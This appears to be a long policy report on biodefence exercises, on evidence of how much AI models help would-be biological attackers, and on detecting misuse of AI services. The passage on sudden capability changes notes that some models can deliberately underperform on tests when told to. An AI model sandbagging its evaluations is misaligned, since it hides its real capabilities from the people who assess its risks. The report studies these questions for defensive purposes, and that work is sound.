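A tabletop exercise tests decisions instead of equipment. The best-known one on bioterrorism is Dark Winter, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and three other organisations held near Washington on 22 and 23 June 2001. Former senior officials played members of the National Security Council responding to a smallpox outbreak. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Oklahoma governor Frank Keating played himself. The exercise was meant to show national leaders what decisions they would have to make in a biological attack.

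The players found that they knew little about managing an epidemic, lacked the information they needed and disagreed about the powers of the federal government and the states. They had about 12 million doses of vaccine, which soon ran out. Their remaining options were mostly restrictions on movement, which were unpopular and hard to enforce. Hospitals had almost no spare capacity.

The dispute over Dark Winter concerns how fast the disease spread. The designers assumed that in the early stages each patient would infect ten others, a figure they based on outbreaks in Europe after the Second World War. Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (2001) found that, historically, each patient had infected fewer than two others on average. Raymond Gani and Steve Leach (2001) estimated between 3.5 and 6 in populations with little immunity. The choice matters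 because the difference compounds with each round of infection. One case leads to 100 new cases in the second round if each patient infects ten others, but to nine if each infects three.

A lower assumed transmission rate would have made the vaccine last longer and given the players more choices, so Dark Winter is poor evidence of how bad a smallpox attack would be. Its findings about hospitals and legal powers depend much less on that rate. For example, leaders need to know who can order a quarantine however fast the disease spreads. Designers could separate the two kinds of finding by running the exercise again with a slower outbreak and keeping the conclusions that still hold.

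The government acted most fully on the lesson about the vaccine shortage. By the end of 2001 it had ordered enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country. Dark Winter was probably one reason, but the anthrax letters had arrived after the exercise, and the government had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000. In December 2002 President Bush announced a vaccination campaign meant to start with around half a million health workers. Fewer than 40,000 volunteered, partly because the vaccine had side effects and the threat seemed remote. Fear of Iraqi weapons had helped prompt the campaign, but no evidence of Iraqi smallpox weapons ever emerged. Stockpiling vaccine was easier to defend because it exposed nobody to its risks unless an outbreak occurred.

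### The TOPOFF exercises

Congress wanted larger exercises that involved the people who would respond to a real attack. This led to TOPOFF, short for "top officials", a series in which federal, state and local agencies practised their response to CBRN attacks. The first exercise took place in May 2000 in Colorado, New Hampshire and the Washington area, and most participants did not know when it would start. The second, in Seattle and Chicago in May 2003, involved more than 8,500 people and cost about $16 million. The third, in Connecticut and New Jersey in April 2005, involved more than 10,000 people, and Britain and Canada held parallel exercises.

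Thomas Inglesby, Rita Grossman and Tara O'Toole (2001) studied the biological part of the first exercise, in Denver. Officials made important decisions in conference calls with as many as 100 people, it was often unclear who was in charge, and hospitals had too few staff and supplies. In the second exercise, in 2003, agencies gave decision-makers conflicting predictions of where contamination would spread. After the third, the DHS inspector general reported that officials at all levels still did not properly understand the new national emergency plan. Confusion over responsibilities hampered the response to Hurricane Katrina four months after that exercise.

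Confusion about who was in charge recurred across the series, which suggests that rehearsing a problem every few years does not solve it. The confusion persisted partly because the government kept changing the structure it was testing. DHS did not exist during the first exercise, and the plan that officials misunderstood in 2005 was only months old.

The later exercises also gave participants much more notice, with seminars beforehand. Critics complained that this turned the exercises into rehearsals. Notice is reasonable when the purpose is to train thousands of people, and it avoids disrupting hospitals treating real patients. But it makes the exercise a poor measure of how participants would cope with a surprise.

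### Britain's pandemic exercises

The UK held at least two exercises in 2016 whose lessons would have been useful in 2020. In Exercise Alice, in February, health officials discussed an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome, which is caused by a coronavirus. The issues they raised included the supply of protective equipment, contact tracing and quarantine. Exercise Cygnus, a larger exercise in October, tested the response to severe pandemic influenza over three days. About 950 people took part, including ministers and officials from the UK's four governments, health service staff and local emergency planners. The official report on Cygnus concluded that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic.

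By June 2020 the UK government had completed only eight of the 22 actions that followed from Cygnus. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from the work. Hallett (2024), who chairs the Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1*, that the UK was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. She recalls that in 2019 people in the UK and abroad widely believed the country was among the best prepared in the world.

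No one can say how many lives the unfinished actions would have saved. Most of them concerned influenza, and some would have made little difference to Covid-19. Exercise Alice is the more damaging case, because officials discussed a coronavirus four years before the pandemic and then did not build the capacity for mass contact tracing. Planning for the wrong pandemic was therefore only part of the failure, since an exercise on a more similar disease also had little effect on the plans.

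The inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It said governments should publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six. It also recommended red teams from outside government and the civil service to challenge official advice on major emergencies. In autumn 2025, the UK government ran Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise so far. The number of resulting actions it completes will show whether it has learned from Cygnus.

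More recent exercises have included AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that regularly holds tabletop exercises on biological threats at the Munich Security Conference, has used one to discuss a catastrophe made possible by AI tools. Such an exercise has to assume that AI substantially helped the attacker, so it provides no evidence that AI can. It is better suited to questions about responsibility, such as whom an AI company should contact about a suspicious user and which government would lead the response if an outbreak crossed borders.

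### What makes a challenge useful

*Friendly Fire* (Hoffman, 2015), a review of Zenko's book, lists six practices that Zenko draws from his interviews. The leader must want the red team. The team should stand outside the organisation it examines but know it well, and its members should be sceptical but tactful. It should vary its methods. The organisation must be willing to hear bad news and act on it, and should use red teams often enough but not for everything.

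The evidence for these practices comes mostly from practitioners' experience. Zenko told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that consultants only tell stories of success and blame the client for failures. He has since become a partner in a consultancy that offers red-teaming. But the aviation cases support his emphasis on leadership and follow-up. The FAA's team was independent and had access to airports around the world, yet it achieved little because managers did not make sure anyone acted on its reports.

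The more independent a red team is, the less access it tends to have to decision-makers and information. A Marine Corps red teamer told Zenko that his group had been like children put at a separate table, with nobody listening. But a team that works too closely with its hosts begins to share their assumptions. In Britain, Brian Jones had the expertise to challenge the dossier on Iraq but could not see the report his superiors relied on. An outside red team without security clearance could not have seen it either.

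Zenko (2025), in *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming*, advises leaders to bring in a red team as soon as there is a proposal to examine, and to reserve red teaming for the newest and most consequential decisions. He describes an American agency that asked him, some time after the campaign against Islamic State had begun, how to red team its work on Syria. When he explained the conditions for success, the officials realised that their superiors would not accept a challenge to the plan. He thinks not asking for a red team is better than ignoring its findings, because ignoring them teaches staff that disagreement is pointless.

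Hoffman, who worked with the US Marine Corps for nearly 30 years, worries that commanders will leave critical thinking to specialists. He asks why the Corps should train about 20 red teamers instead of teaching the roughly 400 future commanders and planners who attend its schools each year to question their own decisions. His objection is strongest for everyday decisions, because there are too many for a small team to review. Decisions about rare catastrophic attacks are few and can be very expensive, so a specialist team is easier to justify. Even then, the commander has to understand the team's criticism well enough to act on it.

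### Handling sensitive findings

A successful red team produces a description of a weakness, which an attacker might also want. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General left sensitive security information out of its report on the FAA, and the special counsel put only a redacted version of the TSA's reply in the public file. The published material didn't help anyone defeat a checkpoint, but it was enough to hold the agencies to account, because it showed that the tests had gone badly, that nobody had tracked the faults, and what the TSA had promised to change.

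Secrecy can also protect the organisation that failed. Dzakovic argued before the 9/11 Commission that secrecy becomes dangerous when it lets a known weakness continue. Software researchers have a partial solution called responsible disclosure: they report a flaw privately to the developer and publish it only once a fix is available. This works because developers can often release a fix quickly. A gap in biological defences may take years to close, so waiting for a fix could mean never telling the public.

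Zenko recommends involving a large and varied group, partly because people carry out a plan more willingly if they have had a say in it. But when an exercise deals with biological threats, each extra participant is another person who learns about any weaknesses it finds. An agency could invite a broad group to examine its assumptions about responsibilities and supplies, and share technical findings only with the people who need them to fix the weaknesses.

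The same division can guide publication. A government can usually publish the number of findings, who is responsible for each and how many remain open past their deadline, while withholding details that would help an attacker. Most lessons from pandemic exercises need even less protection. Exercise Alice's points about protective equipment and contact tracing would hardly have helped a terrorist, but the public did not see them until 2021, more than a year after the coronavirus reached Britain.

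## Measuring whether AI gives attackers new capability

A tabletop exercise on an AI-assisted attack has to assume that AI helped the attacker. Researchers test whether it could by measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a tool such as an AI model than without it.

Most studies compare people who have an AI model and the internet with people who have only the internet. This comparison gets harder to interpret as AI models become as common as search engines. If five companies already offer equally helpful models, a sixth adds almost nothing for an attacker, although the six together may help a great deal. If developers compared each new model only with those already available, they could report little added capability every time while the total help available to attackers kept rising.

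There are four main kinds of public evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest. Benchmarks measure whether a model can answer relevant questions correctly. Expert probing measures whether a specialist can get useful work out of the model. Planning studies measure whether people write better plans with its help, and laboratory trials measure whether they can carry out more of the practical work. The stronger kinds cost more and take longer, so there are far fewer of them.

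### Benchmark questions

The best-known benchmark in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 matched a team of virologists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a more recent AI model, describes the test as 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting that leave out explicitly hazardous material. Beam's developers used only the 107 questions that do not require images, and cautioned that the result did not represent the full test. They also noted that the test measures knowledge relevant to biological risk, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

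The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own private question sets. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to that October. It found that models had outscored biologists with PhDs since early 2024 and now scored up to 60% higher. The biologists averaged 38%, so the best models scored about 61%. On questions about troubleshooting biology experiments, the experts averaged 44% and the best models about 83%.

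People who score 38% on such a test may still run a laboratory well, because they can look things up, ask a colleague and try again. Outperforming the experts is also no longer much use as a warning sign, since every leading model that AISI tested did so at troubleshooting.

These benchmarks measure a model's knowledge, but not how much help a would-be terrorist could get from it. To test how much help models give, the London-based non-profit Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 prompts, based on real terrorist uses, to 27 leading models for its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find, 57% were full refusals, and the remaining tenth or so were of little use.

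The figure of one third is an average across all 27 models, not an estimate of what a typical user would get. Two of the models were altered versions without safety controls, which raises the average. The prompts covered terrorism in general, so the figure doesn't measure help with biological weapons, and nobody tried to act on the answers. However, Tech Against Terrorism calls the result a conservative floor because the test used single questions in English and covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. The result is good evidence that safeguards were uneven in mid-2026, but only weak evidence about whether anyone could carry out a catastrophic attack.

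### Probing by experts

Specialists can learn more about a model by working with it for hours than by grading its answers to fixed questions. In the newest published example, Anthropic ran an exercise before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Teams had 16 hours to write a report on one of two scientific scenarios with the model's help, and graders scored the reports.

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model. But no report in this or earlier exercises scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

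The model saved a great deal of time but did not produce a plan that the graders thought would work. For most attackers, whether the plan would work matters more, because a terrorist group with a year to spare gains little by saving two weeks. The evidence for the time savings is also weaker than it looks, because it relies on graders' estimates and participants' opinions of what they could have done alone.

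### Planning studies

In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND published one of the first controlled studies of uplift. Teams playing attackers planned a hypothetical biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using an AI model. Experts found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans. The study used models from 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

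Developers were slow to publish their own studies. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven leading AI companies, Anthropic, had published one. In Anthropic's study, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan, either with the internet alone or with a version of Claude without safeguards. Groups that small can reveal a very large effect but will often miss a moderate one.

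AISI has since reported a much clearer result. Non-experts who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. The 95% confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The practical importance of an odds ratio of 4.7 depends heavily on what share of the internet group wrote a feasible plan. If 10% had, the ratio would imply that about 34% of the AI group did, which is 3.4 times the share rather than 4.7 times. If 50% had, it would imply about 82%, or 1.6 times the share.

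Better models probably explain much of the difference between this result and RAND's, although the tasks and participants also differed. AISI checked some AI-written plans in a real laboratory and found them workable, so those plans did not just look good on paper. But a novice could still fail to carry out a plan that works for a trained scientist.

### The trial of 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work in the largest public trial of its kind. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). From June to August 2025, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together represented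 the laboratory side of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The AI group had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, and far fewer did so than anyone had expected.

| Completed the three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
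|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The actual percentages represent four and five people, and nine successes were too few for the trial to answer its main question. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate ran from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

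Hong and colleagues calculated that with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial would have come out negative 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and at least 95% of the time if AI had no effect. The negative result is therefore weak evidence against a doubling, favouring no effect by a factor of only about 1.5. It is better evidence against a tripling, with a factor of about 3.5.

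The other results suggest that AI may have helped modestly. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was on a task that 69% completed with AI and 55% without, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A statistical model pooling all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a finding.

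Over the eight weeks, participants who used AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model, which would make sense if much of the skill is tacit and easier to learn by watching someone.

Participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They had a fully equipped laboratory with the right materials in stock, did not need to work in secret, and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks and could not study the subject at home, whereas a determined attacker might keep going for years. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial. The researchers registered their main measure before the participants started, so they could not have picked a more convenient one later.

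### What AISI and the developers have concluded

AISI has not published a conclusion on whether any model would enable a biological attack. The closest it has come is to say that some of the barriers that limited risky research to trained specialists are eroding. It adds that its tests omit some factors that determine real-world impact and may underestimate what models can do.

It also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had an AI model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. These results do not yet measure uplift, because no success rates have been published for people who had no model. Heavier users may also have succeeded because they were more determined. Hong and colleagues found no reliable link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded. As of late November 2026, the AI Security Institute's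 blog listed no newer uplift trial, and its latest posts on biology were about specialised biological tools.

Anthropic publishes explicit judgements against two thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, one of the documents it releases with each model, defines them as follows:

- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential.
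- CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it could replace the rare specialists whom even a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

CB-1 is therefore closer to the threat from individuals and small cells, while CB-2 is closer to the threat from a state or a rich organisation such as Aum Shinrikyo.

Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, but it acknowledged that this was difficult to say with full confidence for Opus 5. The classification is a precaution taken under uncertainty, so it does not prove that the model can enable a science graduate to carry out a biological attack. Anthropic also says that a model's exact capability level matters less once the necessary protections are in place. That is reasonable for the company but less helpful to governments, which need to know how dangerous a similar model would be if another developer released it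 without those protections.

In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can therefore provide serious uplift and still be below CB-2, which requires it to replace the experts rather than just assist a team. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, also put that model below the threshold "with some uncertainty".

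Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also concluded that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that limited its ability to replace scarce experts. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either, and Mowshowitz agreed. These judgments may not all be comparable, because Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to the threshold for new weapons.

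All of them describe the underlying model, but what the public can get from it also depends on safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model, but that Fable, which is open to everyone, has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

OpenAI and Google have made similar judgements about their models. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, which roughly corresponds to CB-1, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The following month Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for CBRN uplift. Both companies have since released much stronger models.

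### Reading the results in both directions

The trial of 153 novices is fair evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not help amateurs much, although it could easily have missed a doubling of the odds. It is a poor guide to the models of December 2026, because it ended in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5 was available to participants only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

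At least one relevant ability was also very new. AISI first saw models beat experts at troubleshooting from photographs in mid-2025. A novice who can't describe what has gone wrong may well be able to photograph it, but 40% of the AI group in the trial never uploaded an image. People have since had more than a year to get used to working with AI, so the same models might help a new group of novices more than they helped the first.

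A high benchmark score is also easy to over-interpret. Specialists write the questions in technical language and can tell a good answer from a bad one, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models in the trial were chosen partly for their strong benchmark scores, yet their users rarely finished. The trial suggests that when a new model beats the virologists, officials should conclude that a skilled user could get expert-level advice from it, but should wait for better evidence before concluding that an unskilled user could produce anything.

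AI raised the odds of a feasible written plan nearly fivefold in AISI's study, but its estimated effect on practical laboratory tasks was much smaller and may have been zero. These results are fairly consistent with each other, because language models are best suited to supplying knowledge that can be written down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about tacit knowledge therefore still has some force for laboratory work, but is now considerably weaker for planning.

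The strongest evidence is about the oldest models, because the trial took two months to run and another six to publish. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos in less time, between June and November 2026. Judgements about the newest models therefore depend mostly on benchmarks and small exercises with experts.

### Whether the tests would catch a sudden change

Mowshowitz agrees with most of Anthropic's conclusions but doubts the method. Each model does moderately better than the last, and the company then decides whether the improvement crosses a threshold. He wants Anthropic to specify what result would have been enough. He also expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and is not convinced these tests would reveal it beforehand.

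He has a good case. The feasibility scores have stayed at 3 out of 10 or below, but in the passages he quotes, Anthropic does not say whether a 5 or an 8 would change its decision. If it chose the threshold only after seeing the score, it could explain away almost any result.

Automated tests could give faster warning, because a developer can run them on every version of a model. But MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that Anthropic's decision rested mostly on exercises with people, which showed shortcomings in the model that the automated tests were not designed to measure. The exercises are slow and small, so they are the part of the process most likely to lag behind a rapid improvement.

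Capability can also change after the tests are over. AISI has found that agents built on the same model do better with well-designed tools, and that the usual limits on computing power lead testers to underestimate what agents can do. A model that fell short of a threshold in September could therefore cross it in December, even if the model itself had not changed. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. AISI has shown that some models can do this when told to, but as of its December 2025 report it had not seen one do so unprompted.

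Partial progress is the most promising early warning sign in the published studies. In the novice trial, completion rates hardly differed, but the AI group was ahead at nearly every intermediate step. If AI begins to remove the practical barriers, more people should complete the intermediate steps before many complete the whole task. Repeating the same trial every year with the newest models would make such a trend visible. So far, uplift studies have used different tasks, participants and models each time, which makes them as hard to compare as the airport tests.

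A yearly trial would still miss a jump in capability that came a month after it ended. Developers would need to run a cheaper version before each major release and use the full trial to check that the cheaper one was measuring the right thing.

### What counter-terrorism analysts would also ask

Uplift tests measure how much AI adds to an attacker's capability, which is one part of a threat assessment. Starting with capability makes sense. Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that a lack of capability has historically limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has.

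A counter-terrorism analyst would also ask who would use AI's help, whether they could work together, and how likely the authorities would be to notice them. Researchers recruit and pay the volunteers in a trial, so it doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack. AI could increase that number, since people who would once have given up early might keep going. Intent is not purely hypothetical, as Anthropic has blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

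Suppose ten groups attempt an attack over some period, the authorities stop eight, and each of the other two has a 5% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.1.

| Change, added to those above it | Expected successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.10 |
| AI makes success 1.4 times as likely | 0.14 |
| Twice as many groups try | 0.28 |
| The authorities stop 70% of groups instead of 80% | 0.42 |

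A laboratory trial would measure only the first increase. In this example the other two matter more, so a developer that looked only at the trial would report a modest uplift even though the risk had quadrupled. Risk can also fall despite the uplift. If the authorities stopped 95% of the 20 groups, the expected number would fall to 0.07, lower than without AI.

It is unclear whether AI would make plots easier or harder to detect. Attackers who can ask a model have less need to recruit a specialist, who might refuse, tell someone or turn out to be an informant. However, a conversation with a company's model can leave a record that a book does not, and attackers would still have to buy equipment and find somewhere to work, which could expose them.

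Organisation is the hardest of these to test. Hong and colleagues' participants worked alone, and Anthropic's teams worked together openly for 16 hours. No ethical experiment could reproduce the secrecy, mistrust and fear of arrest inside a group like Aum. AI might make those conditions matter less by reducing the need for a large organisation, but none of the published trials was designed to test whether it does.

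Developers cannot estimate most of the numbers in the table. MI5 and its counterparts know more about how many people attempt such attacks and how often they are caught, but they usually can't publish this information. They also can't measure a new model's abilities without the developer's co-operation. A full assessment would need a developer to estimate the change in success rates and a body such as JTAC to judge who might take advantage of it.

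## Watching for AI misuse and deciding when to act

In October 2026, the UK announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), which could combine MI5's knowledge of suspects with AI developers' knowledge of models. AITAC is part of MI5 and brings in specialists from the National Cyber Security Centre, the National Crime Agency and the AI Security Institute (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). It produces all-source assessments, which combine secret intelligence with other evidence such as technical tests and published research. These assessments are meant to "separate the bluster from the realities" (Khanna, 2026, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*).

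AITAC is MI5's third centre of this kind, after JTAC, which covers terrorism, and another for threats from foreign states. Like JTAC, it is meant to produce one shared assessment, which McCallum calls "a single version of the truth", instead of competing views from different departments.

An agreed assessment stops ministers from choosing whichever view suits them, but it can be wrong, as Britain's agreed view of Iraq's weapons was in 2002. AITAC can reduce this risk by recording disagreements and letting its specialists see the evidence behind each judgement, which Brian Jones was not allowed to do. It should also not copy JTAC's single threat level, because common misuses of AI, such as fraud and propaganda, would determine that level.

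### Who gains from AI

In his October speech, McCallum ranked bioweapons as the most worrying misuse of AI but said this potential had not yet been realised, according to Egypt Independent's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). He added that after 30 years of assessing threats he was "not easy to alarm". His experience is a reason to take his judgement seriously, but outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind it.

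One of McCallum's concerns was that "comparatively low sophistication actors" could become more capable if governments failed to put effective guardrails around AI. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the *Guardian* that the more immediate concern was states and well-resourced groups, because AI amplifies expertise that people already have. AITAC should look for amateurs in extremist networks if McCallum is right, and for trained scientists with laboratories if Lentzos is right.

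### Anthropic's five biology cases

The best public evidence about misuse in biology fits Lentzos's view better. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. As far as the company knew, no private company had published such evidence before (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

Three of the cases involved viruses and two involved toxins. The users were working scientists, some in state-supported programmes. One case involved a platform that served dozens of researchers, including some with links to military institutions. All the research was dual-use, meaning it could serve peaceful purposes, such as developing vaccines or painkillers, as well as harmful ones.

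The amount of help varied. Filters restricted one researcher to Anthropic's least capable models, which the company judged gave mainly clerical help. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. Such a draft could save a scientist a lot of time, but it does not show that anyone made a weapon.

Anthropic wrote of the users that it does "not assert that they intended harm", so the disclosure is weaker evidence of intent than its subject suggests. Much of the suspicious behaviour has an innocent explanation. Users hid their locations, as a weapons scientist might, but an honest scientist would also have to do this to use Claude in a country where Anthropic does not offer it. In the fifth case, a researcher asked Claude to keep the identities of the agents vague in official progress reports.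 This request is more suspicious, although ordinary secrecy about a state project could explain it.

A scientist's intent may also reveal little about the programme they work for. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. An investigator who correctly judged their intentions would still have missed the weapons programme. People who openly state a harmful aim are easier to identify, but Anthropic notes that they are often not very sophisticated.

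Anthropic took the cases as evidence that scientists linked to "state actors of concern" want to use its models for dual-use research, not of an imminent threat. It did not link any of the five cases to a terrorist group. The cases can't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic selected notable examples and could see only its own service. Amateurs may be missing from the cases because filters stopped them early, so McCallum's concern about them could still be justified.

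### How Boko Haram used AI

Boko Haram clearly intends violence, but it is uncertain how much AI has helped it. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both main factions, one of which is now part of Islamic State.

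ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reported that Juelich's study, published on 10 July 2026, found the factions using AI at every stage of military activity, from preparation to reviews afterwards. They had dedicated AI units and organised training in using chatbots. In an interview published in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich said terrorist groups had adopted AI faster and more systematically than researchers had thought. None of the reported uses involved chemical or biological weapons.

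Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) describes the study as one of the first in-depth field studies of an active terrorist group's use of advanced AI. The study is good evidence against the view that jihadists adopt AI slowly and use it mainly for propaganda. It is weaker evidence that AI made the attacks more effective, because former members may misremember or exaggerate, and the study had no comparison group without AI.

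The factions used AI for kinds of violence they already practised, which fits the description of terrorists as capable adopters. The dedicated units may matter more to the risk of rare catastrophic attacks than any particular use of AI, because a group that already trains its members to work with AI could try a new application sooner than one starting from nothing. That is a reason to watch such groups more closely, but not evidence that they want a biological weapon.

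### Why most flagged users would be innocent

An AI company looking for would-be attackers has to search a far larger population than MI5's list of leads. A hypothetical example shows how this affects the results. It makes these assumptions:

- 100 million people use the service in a year.
- Ten of them are seriously trying to develop a biological weapon. Nobody knows the real number.
- A detector flags 90% of dangerous users and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others.
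- Each user counts once, and dangerous users do not change their behaviour to avoid the detector.

The detector would flag nine dangerous users and about 100,000 innocent ones. The chance that a flagged user is dangerous is:

9 ÷ (9 + 100,000) ≈ 0.009%

This is about 1 in 11,000, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of users correctly. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

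| Change | Dangerous users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Chance that a flagged user is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 100,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| The detector catches every dangerous user | 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| There are 100 dangerous users, not ten | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| The detector wrongly flags one in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 1 in 112 |

Reducing false alarms therefore helps investigators far more than catching the one remaining dangerous user. The last assumption in the list is also optimistic, because adversaries who adapt would try to look like ordinary users. If they succeeded, the detector would catch fewer of them but flag just as many innocent people.

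Published enforcement figures are not enough to calculate how often bans are mistaken. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for violations of every kind, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. In the same period, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. Neither percentage is an error rate, because most banned users did not appeal, and some of them may have been innocent. The eightfold rise in bans also does not show that misuse rose as much, because Anthropic may also have got better at finding it.

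### What this means for investigators and privacy

A large company could afford to check 100,000 flags. If each took half an hour, the work would occupy about 30 full-time reviewers for a year. If the company instead sent every flag to the police, and each inquiry took an officer one week, the work would occupy more than 2,000 officers for a year, almost all of them investigating innocent people.

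Further checks can shorten the list. Suppose company reviewers keep 90% of the dangerous users on the list and 1% of the innocent ones. That would leave about 1,000 people, eight of them dangerous. A second check with the same accuracy would leave about 17 people, seven of them dangerous. The police could reasonably investigate 17 people, although the company would have missed three of the ten attackers.

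This calculation assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes. But if a filter flags a virologist's questions, a person who reads them will probably flag them too. Checking whether she works at a real hospital laboratory is more likely to clear her. Anthropic similarly found in its five cases that filters cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, and argued that companies also need information about users' accounts and institutions.

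Such checks reduce privacy for everyone, because a company has to keep records and verify identities before it knows whom to suspect. Scientists would lose more privacy than other users. Suppose a million of the 100 million users work in biology or medicine and receive 90,000 of the false flags. Each year, a stranger would read the conversations of 9% of this group, compared with about 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. Some scientists might stop asking AI legitimate questions about dangerous diseases.

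Investigators can also start with a smaller group in which dangerous research is more common. Anthropic did this when it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such a search produces a manageable list, but it puts scientists under suspicion because of their employer and would miss a lone attacker with no institutional ties.

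An AI company can refuse a single request on weak evidence, because a mistaken refusal does little harm to an innocent user. It should have much stronger evidence before it closes someone's account, and independent evidence of danger before it gives their name to the police.

### Agreeing in advance when to act

Officials face a similar choice when the evidence is about a whole technology rather than one person. They can decide in advance which observable signs of a changing threat to track (indicators) and at what level they will act (the trigger).

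Raj Panjabi gives an example in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026). In 2023, bird flu infected a man in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Joe Biden immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained transmission between people. They worked with health officials to compare cases at nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years, found no unexpected rise, and advised against alerting the president.

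The trigger worked because it was specific and the officials could quickly get the data to check it. Panjabi proposes three triggers for AI and biology, each paired with an action.

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to overcome laboratory problems that used to require an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators test models before release |
| Someone orders a worrying AI-generated genetic sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers of biological design tools add ways to mark and trace their output |
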